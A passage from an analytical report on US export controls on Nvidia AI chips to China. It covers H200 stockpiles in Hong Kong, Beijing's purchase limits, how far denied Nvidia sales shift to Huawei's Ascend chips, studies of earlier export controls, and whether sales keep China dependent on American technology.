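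If those 500,000 chips were in Hong Kong and supplied all of Nvidia's sales in the later quarter, Nvidia would have had about 404,000 left, assuming a price of $25,000 each. Customers had bought at most 132,000 over the two quarters, and if five companies had brought 10,000 each to the mainland, up to 82,000 had yet to be brought in. That makes 486,000, about 114,000 short of the reported stock. Further production after August could account for the difference, or the anonymous estimates could be that imprecise.

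Kessler's testimony leaves little time for the chips to have arrived, though. The United States applies the same chip controls to Hong Kong as to the mainland, so a legal stockpile there needs American licences. If very few chips had shipped to either place by mid-July, nearly all 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong in the following 16 weeks, at more than 36,000 a week. That would be fast, but possible for chips that Nvidia had already made.

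Other explanations would require moving fewer goods. Server makers outside China may have bought some of the chips, in which case Nvidia might not count them as sales to China. Some could be unlicensed chips that brokers collected from other countries. Or Reuters' sources may have been counting chips that companies had reserved, wherever those chips were.

American customs records could settle much of this. Washington's 25% tariff on 600,000 chips valued at $25,000 each would come to $3.75 billion, which should be visible in the tariff data. Until someone checks, the 600,000 figure is reasonable evidence that Beijing was holding back a large supply of H200s, but poor evidence of how many Nvidia had sold.

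Nvidia appears to have stopped shipping to China in November at least partly because of pressure in the United States, so the halt does not show that Beijing had finally blocked purchases. Licensed sales had risen to at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's, so Chinese buyers were taking more chips just before the halt. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that national security concerns were "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's China business was also facing closer scrutiny after the allegations that preceded Huang's resignation.

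### China's chip policy before October 2022

Beijing may have limited purchases of Nvidia chips whatever Washington did, or the American controls may have led it to distrust American chips. Parts of both accounts can be tested against the order of events.

Beijing wanted its own chips before the controls on AI chips began. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, the government's 2015 industrial plan, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. A second chip fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan.

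But these policies did not keep Nvidia out. According to Huang, Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Beijing was paying to create Chinese suppliers while letting companies buy the best foreign chips, as many governments do for industries they want to build up.

Supporters of denial can answer that Beijing had little to protect at that stage. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and reserving the market for it would have left Chinese AI developers short of computing power. In this view, Beijing would have imposed the limits anyway once Chinese chips were good enough. The closest evidence for this concerns software. The Wall Street Journal later reported that in September 2022, a month before the first AI chip controls, Beijing issued a confidential order, known as Document 79, requiring state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

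That order also reflects American influence. The United States blocked Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, cut off the telecoms company ZTE for several months in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei from 2019. Only the 2014 fund and the planning behind Made in China 2025 came before all of these. They are good evidence that Beijing wanted independence without being provoked, but they don't show that it would have rejected H200s in 2026.

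### What changed after the controls

The October 2022 controls do not appear to have turned Beijing against Nvidia at once, since Beijing did not shut the company out in 2023. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit the American rules, China admitted them, and Nvidia's sales there reached $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

Beijing first retaliated against Micron, not Nvidia. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, which Chinese companies could replace with chips from South Korea. In May 2024 it started a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan, larger than either of the first two. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, but gently, because they did not want to handicap Chinese AI developers.

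This gentle discouragement began while Washington still allowed the H20 and almost a year before the regulator summoned Nvidia, which makes it harder to trace Beijing's resistance to the events of 2025. But the discouragement had little effect, which weakens the opposite view too. Chinese companies were still ordering H20s in huge numbers in early 2025.

### Beijing's reaction when Washington reopened sales

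The sharpest change came between July and September 2025, just after Washington agreed to license the H20 again. Explaining the decision on CNBC on 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found these remarks insulting, and that the internet regulator, the planning agency and the industry ministry responded by looking for ways to discourage H20 purchases. The internet regulator summoned Nvidia 16 days after the interview, which is consistent with that report.

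The remark's effect is harder to judge. The account of the leaders' reaction comes from unnamed people, and the regulator's public complaint was about tracking and remote shutdown. Lutnick also described a kind of dependence that Beijing had been spending money to avoid since 2014. His remark probably helped officials who already wanted tougher limits get their way. But an insult to the H20's buyers does not explain why the limits spread to the RTX Pro 6000D and state-funded data centres, or why they continued for the much better H200.

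The April 2025 order on the H20 is a more plausible American cause of Beijing's stance. Washington stopped sales of a chip designed to meet US export rules, then allowed them again within months. A Chinese company planning a data centre around Nvidia chips has to expect the same to happen to the next model. Lifting the restriction does not remove that risk, so Beijing's refusal to welcome the H20 back is consistent with real distrust as well as protectionism.

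The terms for the H200 fit a fear of another cut-off, or a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, better than a fear of backdoors. Officials who mainly feared backdoors would want Nvidia's chips kept away from the country's most advanced AI laboratories, but those laboratories were among the companies told they could apply. If supplies were cut off again, a laboratory could finish a training run on chips it already owned, but a popular AI service would need more inference chips every month. The terms also protect Chinese chipmakers by leaving them the work they can already do.

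Beijing's goal of replacing Nvidia came first, and American policy probably affected how soon and how severely Beijing acted on it. Supporters of denial have good evidence that Beijing would have favoured Huawei in some way even without American restrictions, but much less evidence that it would have limited H200 purchases to fewer than 200,000.

### How many sales American denial costs

With two governments in the way, Nvidia's sales cannot exceed the tightest of three limits:

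sales = the smallest of (what companies want, what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits)

For 2026, companies requested licences for 3.4 million chips, Washington had approved 879,868 by May, and Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s. Even if the requests were inflated, Beijing's reported limit was the lowest of the three figures. Washington could have refused licences for more than three quarters of the chips it approved without reducing sales to the mainland. Refusing all of them would have reduced sales by at most 200,000 chips, or about 6% of the number requested.

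That calculation treats Beijing's limit as fixed. If Beijing set the limit because of the controls since 2022, then earlier American policy also caused much of the gap between 200,000 and what companies wanted, and new licences do not quickly undo that effect. The low figure is therefore the right one for deciding on the next licence, but it is too low for judging whether the whole policy since 2022 was a mistake.

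Beijing may also adjust its limit as Chinese supply changes. Officials loosened it in the summer of 2026, when companies were short of computing power and Chinese memory was scarce. If they tighten it again as Huawei's output grows, while Washington's policy stays the same, the better explanation would be that they are protecting Chinese chipmakers. Distrust of American supply would be the better explanation if they relax the limit after Washington offers a supply it cannot easily revoke.

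Deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 are due to begin in early 2027 and should show sooner what Beijing will allow, because the card is so similar to the RTX Pro 6000D, for which the regulator told companies to cancel their orders. If customs officers let in hundreds of thousands of the new cards, Beijing's rule against weak Nvidia cards was always less strict than it sounded. If the cards are held up in Hong Kong like the H200s, Nvidia needs Beijing's permission even for products it can sell without a US licence.

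## Working out whether a denied Nvidia chip becomes a Huawei sale

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip may buy one from Huawei, find another supplier, or go without. The displacement rate is the amount of Huawei computing power that goes unsold for each unit of Nvidia computing power sold in China. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s there, equal to 1,000 H100s in computing power, and Huawei's Ascend sales fall by 200 H100-equivalents as a result. The displacement rate is then 20%, and China ends up with 800 H100-equivalents more than it would have without the sale. If the sale were blocked, Huawei would sell the other 200.

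### What sets the rate

The rate depends mostly on whether Huawei has a queue of customers. If a company near the front of the queue gets H200s and cancels its Ascend order, Huawei ships those Ascends to the next company in line and sells as many as before. Only when the queue runs out does another H200 leave an Ascend in the warehouse. With everything measured in H100-equivalents:

displacement rate = (Nvidia sales − unmet demand) ÷ Nvidia sales

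The rate is zero as long as unmet demand exceeds Nvidia's sales. The formula assumes that every H200 buyer would otherwise have taken Ascends, so the true rate is lower if some would have gone without.

The result is very different if Huawei has chips to spare and its customers have fixed budgets. At $25,000 each, 500,000 H200s cost $12.5 billion. At 80,000 yuan each, roughly the price in September 2026, the same money would buy about 1.05 million of Huawei's 950PRs, or around 530,000 H100-equivalents. The displacement rate would be about 106%, so buying the H200s would leave China with slightly less rated computing power than buying only from Huawei. Companies might still prefer the H200s for their faster memory and better software.

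The effect of denying H200s also depends on the kind of quota the state sets. If officials limit the total computing power that a company may install, each H200 takes the place of Ascends. If they require a minimum share of Chinese chips, a company that gets more H200s has to order more Ascends too, so denying it H200s can even reduce Huawei's sales. In its reported terms for the H200, Beijing told companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, which is closer to a minimum share.

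The displacement rate covers only Huawei. An H200 can also replace a Cambricon chip or a chip that the buyer was renting in Malaysia. In either case, China gains less computing power than the rate implies.

### Three cases for 500,000 H200s

Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Dividing the displaced computing power by 0.59, the average for Huawei's 2026 chips, gives the number of unsold Ascends. The last column is that number multiplied by $8,000 per chip, Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion divided by 1.5 million chips.

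| Displacement rate | China's gain in H100-equivalents | Unsold Ascends | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Huawei's lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500,000 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| 25% | 375,000 | 212,000 | 14% | $1.7 billion |
| 100% | 0 | 850,000 | 56% | $6.8 billion |

The queue formula gives the 25% case when unmet demand is 375,000 H100-equivalents, or about 640,000 Ascends. In the 100% case, there is no queue.

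For work that depends on memory bandwidth, full displacement would leave about 930,000 Ascends unsold instead of 850,000. The figures in the revenue column are probably too low, because Huawei has raised its prices since it made the $12 billion forecast.

### Queues, stock and prices in 2026

If denied Nvidia chips became Huawei sales at a high rate, then after a large shipment of H200s cleared customs, Huawei's distributors would have Ascends in stock, delivery times would shorten, and Huawei would offer discounts. If the rate were near zero, customers would wait as long and pay as much for Ascends as they did before the shipment.

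Signs in 2026 suggested that few denied Nvidia chips were becoming Huawei sales. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out by late August. 虎嗅网 reports that Eric Xu urged Huawei's suppliers to produce more, faster, and that the company had no plans yet for a full push into foreign markets. If Huawei had unsold chips, it would have good reason to look for customers abroad.

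Prices rose too. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives the following changes:

- The 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.
- The 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000.
- The price that Huawei indicated for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to above 250,000 yuan. That is more than three times what Reuters' sources had given in March for the version with faster memory, though the two prices may not cover the same hardware.

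Reuters' sources attributed the 910C's price rise to the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the rise alone doesn't prove that demand was strong. But if demand had been weak, the higher price would have driven away some customers and left unsold stock, and the 910C sold out. The price of the 950PR also rose by a third, although it probably uses no HBM. Cheaper kinds of memory may have become more expensive too, but strong demand probably explains part of that increase.

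Huawei's rivals were short of chips too. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and sent ByteDance chips that Iluvatar had set aside for itself. Huawei was already ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier, so ByteDance evidently couldn't get everything it wanted from Huawei.

These shortages developed while Nvidia was mostly absent, so they don't prove that Huawei would have kept its queue of buyers if Nvidia had sold 500,000 H200s. Nvidia's revenue implies that it sold about 96,000 H200s from August to October, too few to test this. If a fifth of the requests for 3.4 million American chips reflected real needs, unmet demand was 680,000 H100-equivalents and the displacement rate would have been zero. If only a tenth reflected real needs, unmet demand was 340,000 and the displacement rate could have reached 32%. A reasonable estimate of the rate for 2026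 is therefore between zero and about a third, with the lower half of that range more likely.

### The H20 stop of April 2025

Washington's sudden stop to H20 sales to China in April 2025 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether Huawei gains the sales Nvidia loses. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing and researchers can see what follows.

A simple before-and-after comparison of IDC's shipment figures for the two halves of 2025 shows Nvidia's falling by about 221,000 units and Huawei's rising by about 198,000. The table counts Nvidia's lost units as H20s. For Huawei's extra units, it uses the 910C's memory bandwidth and Huawei's 2025 average for computing power.

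| Measure | Nvidia's fall | Huawei's rise | Rise as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 221,000 | 198,000 | 90% |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | 880,000 | 630,000 | 72% |
| H100-equivalents | 33,000 | 135,000 | about 400% |

Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's gain was four times Nvidia's loss. Much of Huawei's growth must therefore have had a cause other than Nvidia's lost sales, though at first glance Huawei seems to have picked up nearly all of them.

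It is hard to credit the stop with that growth, because an Ascend takes about eight months to make. SMIC must have started nearly all the wafers for chips finished in 2025 by the end of April. Huawei could have responded faster by packaging dies it already had from TSMC, but that would have left fewer for 2026. Patel and colleagues thought memory was already limiting Huawei in 2025. They estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year instead of 805,000.

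Other events overlapped with the stop in H20 sales. Chinese companies had rushed to order H20s early in the year because they expected a ban, which raised Nvidia's sales before April and lowered them afterwards. DeepSeek's success in January increased demand for all kinds of AI chips. Some companies moved their training to Nvidia chips abroad. Washington agreed in July to license the H20 again, and Beijing started discouraging purchases within weeks. American denial alone therefore kept the H20 out for about three months.

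ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours selling the H200, argues that Beijing's reaction shows the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. After Washington stopped blocking the H20, Beijing itself kept the chip out. This does suggest that Beijing valued sales for its own chipmakers more than extra computing power, but it also weakens the case that the American ban gave Huawei those sales.

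A better test would compare private internet firms, which lost their main supplier when H20 sales stopped in April 2025, with state-owned companies that already had to buy Chinese chips and so lost little. If the private firms increased their Ascend purchases much more than the state-owned ones did, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the halt added to Huawei's sales. ByteDance lost the H20 that April but planned large Ascend purchases only for 2026. If other private firms behaved similarly, the halt had little immediate effect on Huawei's sales to them and a much larger one a year later.

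### What think tanks expected sales to add

Supporters of denial usually assume that the displacement rate is close to zero. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that China can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so American chips would mostly add to its computing power. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

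At that scale, the exact displacement rate matters less, because Huawei can't lose more sales than it has. If China bought three million H200s and Huawei sold nothing, China would lose about 880,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei computing power, or 29% of what the H200s provide, for a net gain of 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, also considers quantity the decisive issue, and contrasts a few hundred thousand H200-class chips with several million.

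The Institute for Progress estimated that, of the AI computing power produced in 2026, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much as China if no chips were sold or smuggled, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted. The table uses Epoch AI's later production estimates to check those figures. It subtracts the H200s from Nvidia's worldwide output of 23 million H100-equivalents and adds them to Huawei's 880,000, assuming they don't displace any Huawei chips.

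| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Chinese supply in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's remaining output as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 26 |
| 132,000, the most that Nvidia's revenue implies up to October | 1.01 million | 23 |
| 880,000, if all licensed chips were H200s | 1.76 million | 13 |
| 3.4 million, if all requested chips were H200s | 4.28 million | 4.6 |

The 4.6 in the last row is within the Institute for Progress's range. Reaching 1.2 would take about 10 million H200s, three times what Chinese companies asked for. The calculation leaves out other American and Chinese chipmakers and assumes that each H200 displaces an equal amount of Nvidia's other production. The Institute for Progress similarly says that H200s would compete with Nvidia's newer chips for memory and packaging if those were scarce.

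Its forecast of Chinese purchases was less accurate. It predicted that companies would buy the H200 in large numbers because Beijing had not restricted it, but in January 2026 customs officers reportedly had orders to turn the chip away. McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to bargain for better chips, but when Washington offered the H200, Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit fewer than 200,000. The forecasts are therefore useful for judging the effects of large sales, but they overstated how many chips China would let in.

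McGuire also underestimated Huawei. His central case assumed it would make 400,000 Ascends in 2025, and he called 800,000 aggressive, but IDC later counted 812,000. He seems to have misread a SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 as a forecast for 2025. His conclusion holds up better than his production figures because he also tested it with the higher numbers. His two scenarios for 2026 work out to about 640,000 and 1.28 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's estimate falls between them.

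Some people in China also think H200s would add to the computing power the country has. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes Chinese commentators who want to buy the best foreign chips because they see a shortage of computing power as the main obstacle to the country's AI. Their opponents put self-reliance first. This disagreement makes most sense if H200s would add to what China has, because otherwise buying them would bring little benefit to weigh against dependence on foreign chips.

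### How denial could help Huawei in later years

The displacement rate for one year leaves out what Huawei does with its earnings and experience, and supporters of sales have a better case here. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that Huawei, protected from foreign competitors and with growing demand at home, has expanded its research and production and made its chips more sophisticated. 虎嗅网 reports that Nvidia gave investors a similar warning in its August 2026 quarterly report, which says its difficulty competing for Chinese data centres is helping rivals build up their customer and developer bases.

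Denial can raise Huawei's later output in this way only if it brings in extra money or practice that Huawei and its suppliers can turn into more chips.

Huawei's AI chip revenue is expected to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, but not all of that rise is due to Nvidia's absence. If Huawei sells everything it makes whether or not Nvidia can sell in China, denial can raise its revenue only through higher prices. The 950PR's price has risen by about 30%. If Nvidia's absence lets Huawei charge that much more on the expected $12 billion of sales, it adds $3.6 billion a year, though Reuters' sources say that much of the recent price increase went to pay for memory.

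An extra $3.6 billion would matter, because it is about half of the $7.3 billion that Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. But Huawei spent that $7.3 billion while Nvidia was still selling $17.1 billion of products a year in China. Huawei had gone from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest customer for it. Losing access to TSMC gave Huawei a strong reason to build factories regardless of who else was selling AI chips in China.

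Money helps SMIC and CXMT only if they can buy the machines they need. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines at any price, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. Until then, SMIC probably won't be able to make transistors much smaller than it does now.

China can still make more chips at its present level of technology. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described large gaps in the equipment controls. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese firms used the delay to order years' worth of machines. Some SMIC factories could still buy an older Dutch lithography machine that can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Extra money could therefore buy more capacity, which supports the argument for selling Nvidia chips to China.

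CXMT had stockpiled tools too, and could still buy Japanese equipment for drilling the tiny vertical connections that HBM needs. But it had not yet bought all the tools for converting its ordinary memory lines. With a record year for ordinary memory behind it in 2026, CXMT probably had money to invest whether or not Huawei earned more from Ascend. Its low HBM yields look like a bigger obstacle, and fixing them takes engineering time as well as money.

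The Chinese government could replace the $3.6 billion in the example if it wanted to, and it has shown that it will fund its chip industry. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), values the chip fund that China launched in May 2024 at $47.5 billion, about four times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. Patel and colleagues report that the fund put $2 billion into CXMT.

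The Institute for Progress expects Chinese chipmakers to keep expanding regardless of which chips Washington lets Nvidia sell, and cites a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. The forecast dates from when Washington still barred the H200, so it can't show how SMIC would have acted with Nvidia in the market. State money also doesn't fully replace paying customers like ByteDance, which can tell Huawei which faults make its chips expensive to use and buy elsewhere if Huawei doesn't fix them.

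Manufacturers usually cut their costs and raise their yields as they produce more. Suppose, for illustration, that Huawei's cost per chip falls by 20% each time its total production doubles. It made about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025 combined and was expected to make 1.5 million more in 2026. If H200 sales displaced 212,000 of those, the 25% case, Huawei's chips would be about 2.5% more expensive to make at the end of 2026 than if it had lost no production. Losing 850,000 would make them about 12% more expensive.

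The effect would be larger for SMIC alone, because TSMC made many of the earlier dies and SMIC learned nothing from those. It would also build up if Nvidia took sales from Huawei every year. But the effect depends on Nvidia displacing Huawei's sales. If Huawei sells its whole output anyway, SMIC and the packaging plants get the same amount of practice whether or not Nvidia is in the market.

Huawei has to share any benefit with other Chinese chipmakers. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% in two months, and ByteDance also buys from Iluvatar CoreX. Cambricon and Iluvatar compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, so their higher sales can reduce how many Ascends Huawei makes. The claim that denial helps Chinese chipmakers in general is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it helps Huawei.

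### What studies of earlier controls found

Economists have measured how companies responded to earlier American export controls, and the most useful study for this dispute is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In 2007 the United States tightened licensing for goods that could help China's military. The government first listed 77 categories, then dropped 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported goods in the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped ones, using customs, company and patent records from 2000 to 2013. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have developed similarly without the controls.

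| Outcome | Estimated effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |
| Patent applications on controlled technologies by the importers' Chinese suppliers | +361% |

The last row is the closest match to Huawei, a Chinese supplier of the kind of product that customers can no longer get from America. Its percentage is probably so large because these suppliers had filed few such patents before. They became only 4.4 percentage points more likely to file one in a given year.

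Most of the results held up under further checks, but not all. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected importer with a similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in research spending did not. A stricter method that used far fewer companies gave similar but less certain estimates. The response came mainly from private companies, though the sample included too few state-owned companies to say much about them.

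The study is good evidence that controls can make Chinese suppliers innovate more, but it doesn't show that those suppliers replaced the missing goods. Other foreign suppliers fell far short of making up for the lost imports, and the affected companies' sales fell slightly. Patents are also a poor measure of output, since Huawei could file many more patents and still lack the high-bandwidth memory to build more Ascend chips.

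*Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025) makes the stronger claim that Huawei is more innovative now than before Washington cut off its suppliers. This before-and-after comparison of one company shows that the controls didn't stop Huawei from innovating, but Huawei might also have become more innovative without them. The claim also concerns controls on what Huawei can buy, which Washington could keep while letting Nvidia sell chips in China.

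*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied US suppliers whose Chinese customers had been put on American control lists. Across 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than general market movements would predict, measured from 10 trading days before each announcement to 20 days after. The losses averaged $857 million per supplier and came to $130 billion in total. Revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to similar companies, and the suppliers found no replacement customers within three years.

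The Chinese companies on the lists found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers in other countries earned more. This supports the claim that controls send business to rivals. But these controls covered individual Chinese companies, while the AI chip rules cover the whole country and also stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese designers, so a Chinese AI developer has fewer alternatives than the companies in the study did.

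Nvidia has also fared differently from the average supplier. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026 even though it sold hardly any H200s in China, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. The $130 billion may not be a lasting loss for the other suppliers either. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper on how American mutual funds reacted to the same kind of controls, finds that the suppliers' share prices recovered.

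Lower revenue could still hurt American innovation by leaving less money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and finds no substantial evidence of harm. But the companies' spending might have grown even faster without the controls, so this finding doesn't rule out harm.

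*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. In the first year, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales. Mainland Chinese firms gain $9 billion, about 12% of what the American firms lose, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain a total of $62 billion. The model covers all kinds of chips, including many that foreign companies could supply immediately, so the 12% isn't a forecast for AI chips. But it does show that Chinese rivals' gains can be much smaller than American companies' losses.

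CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the economists behind the share-price study, accepts that controls cost American companies money. It argues that those companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that controls have to stop companies in third countries from taking the lost sales. Controls on AI chips have largely done this, so the remaining risk comes from Chinese suppliers.

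### How large the long-run effect would need to be

None of these studies measures how much faster Huawei grows because Nvidia is absent, but we can calculate how large that effect would have to be for denial to leave China with more computing power. If the alternative is to sell China 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, and those sales would not displace any of Huawei's, denial would have to raise Huawei's annual output by more than 500,000 H100-equivalents.

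| Year | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Share that denial would have to account for |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 880,000 | 57% |
| 2028, with only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 2030, Epoch AI's optimistic projection | 12 to 18 million | 3% to 4% |

The required share is implausibly high for 2026, because so much of Huawei's output used foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled. It is still very high for 2028. By 2030, a fairly small effect on Huawei's growth would be enough if Chinese memory production expands as quickly as the optimistic projection assumes.

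The case for sales is harder to make if Washington would otherwise allow more of them. With annual sales of 3.4 million H100-equivalents, denial would have to account for 19% to 28% of Huawei's 2030 output. By then, Chinese developers would also have lost several years of extra computing power, which they could have used to train models and earn money from customers. The case for sales therefore requires that denial speed up Huawei's growth substantially, or that Huawei's position in the 2030s matter more than what Chinese AI developers can do before then.

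## Testing whether sales keep China dependent on American technology

Selling Nvidia chips to China could make sense even if it took few sales from Huawei, provided it kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang used to argue that it would, as The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) recalls. But people use "dependent" for three different things:

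- Hardware reliance: companies need Nvidia's chips to do their work.
- Software reliance: developers' code and skills are tied to CUDA.
- Leverage: Washington can get something from Beijing by threatening to cut off either one.

A company can rely entirely on Nvidia's hardware without giving Washington any leverage. Suppose a Chinese laboratory owns 10,000 H200s and no other chips, and Washington threatens to stop sales unless Beijing makes some concession. The laboratory's existing chips would keep working if sales stopped. If a fifth of them wore out each year, it would need 2,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 4,000 Ascend 950s, to maintain its computing capacity. Beijing could ignore the threat if Huawei could supply those chips.

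The threat is more serious if the laboratory wants to grow. If it planned to have 20,000 H200s by the end of the year, a cut-off would leave it with 8,000, and it would need more than 23,000 Ascend 950s to make up the difference. Leverage therefore depends less on how many Nvidia chips a company already has than on how many more it needs and what else it can buy. It also depends on whether Beijing minds the shortage enough to make concessions.

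Renting China access to chips gives Washington more leverage than selling the chips, because a foreign data centre can cut off a customer immediately. Software gives Washington less leverage, because CUDA already runs on Chinese servers and an export ban wouldn't remove it. CUDA mainly prolongs China's reliance on Nvidia hardware by making it harder to switch to other chips.

In 2026 China relied a good deal on American chips, but there was little sign that this gave Washington leverage. Every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China, according to Technopolis News. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad. Yet Beijing was turning away most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, which made it hard for Washington to gain leverage by threatening to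 cut them off.

### The argument for sales

The argument has four premises, which different people emphasise:

- **Sales keep Chinese companies on American chips.** This is Huang's claim about dependence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States.
- **That slows Huawei.** Huang argues that giving up the market speeds China's push for self-sufficiency, Tom's Hardware reports. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended H20 sales in July 2025 on similar grounds: he didn't want to leave Huawei the whole Chinese market.
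- **The revenue pays for American research.** Huang called the controls a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, according to Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*. Supporters of sales add that some of this money would have gone into better chips.
- **Washington can cut supply later.** Huang has little reason to advertise this one, since it would put off his customers. But without it, dependence is good for Nvidia's business and does little for American foreign policy.

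Nvidia complained about "outdated" controls in October 2026, as Chinese companies were ordering millions of its RTX Pro 5500 cards. The orders are good evidence that these companies still want American chips, but poor evidence that the controls kept the cards from them, because Nvidia needs no licence to sell that card and still expected to fill only a small part of the orders. Stan reports that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data-centre platform, from 2027. Looser rules would let Nvidia offer China a better chip, but it would still have to decide which customers' chips to make first.

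### Companies that bought from Nvidia and built their own

China's largest internet companies started work on their own AI chips while they could still buy Nvidia's best. Baidu announced its first Kunlun chip in 2018. Alibaba set up T-Head the same year and presented an inference chip in 2019. Tencent invested in Enflame, a Shanghai chip start-up, and announced its own chip in 2021. They did this before the first controls on AI chips in October 2022, but after Washington had cut ZTE off from American suppliers, which may have worried them.

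Fear of sanctions can't be the whole explanation, because American companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own chips, even though they can buy as many as Nvidia will sell them. A company that spends billions of dollars a year with one supplier has good commercial reasons to want an alternative.

Purchases from Huawei also grew while Nvidia was selling. Nvidia's sales in China reached a record $17.1 billion in the fiscal year that fell mostly in 2024. In 2024, Huawei shipped about half a million Ascend chips by SemiAnalysis's count, and ByteDance ordered over 100,000 of them. Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market that year at 66%, according to Tom's Hardware, while Huang put it at 95% before the controls. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but a third of the market had apparently gone to other suppliers before Washington stopped H20 sales.

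Supporters of sales can reasonably reply that the amounts matter. Private companies mostly resisted the 910C while they had Nvidia chips, and ByteDance planned large Ascend purchases only after losing access to the H20.

Nvidia's presence probably limited how much these companies spent on Ascend and how hard they worked on Huawei's software, but they still prepared to leave Nvidia. It also didn't necessarily reduce Huawei's output, which depends mostly on memory.

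### What China contributes to Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's annual filings report its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, by billing location. Its financial years end in late January.

| Period | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| Fiscal 2023 | $5.8 billion | $27.0 billion | 21% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $10.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
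| Fiscal 2025 | $17.1 billion | $130.5 billion | 13% |
| August to October 2026, licensed chips only | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 2% |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because the annual figures include gaming graphics cards and everything else Nvidia sold in China. China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, even though sales there more than doubled, because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Nvidia's sales in China in fiscal 2025, $17.1 billion, equal about two weeks of its revenue at the late-2026 rate.

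Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. If the same share of its Chinese revenue went to research, China paid for roughly $1.7 billion of it. That money was useful, but Nvidia could now replace it with a few days of growth in other markets.

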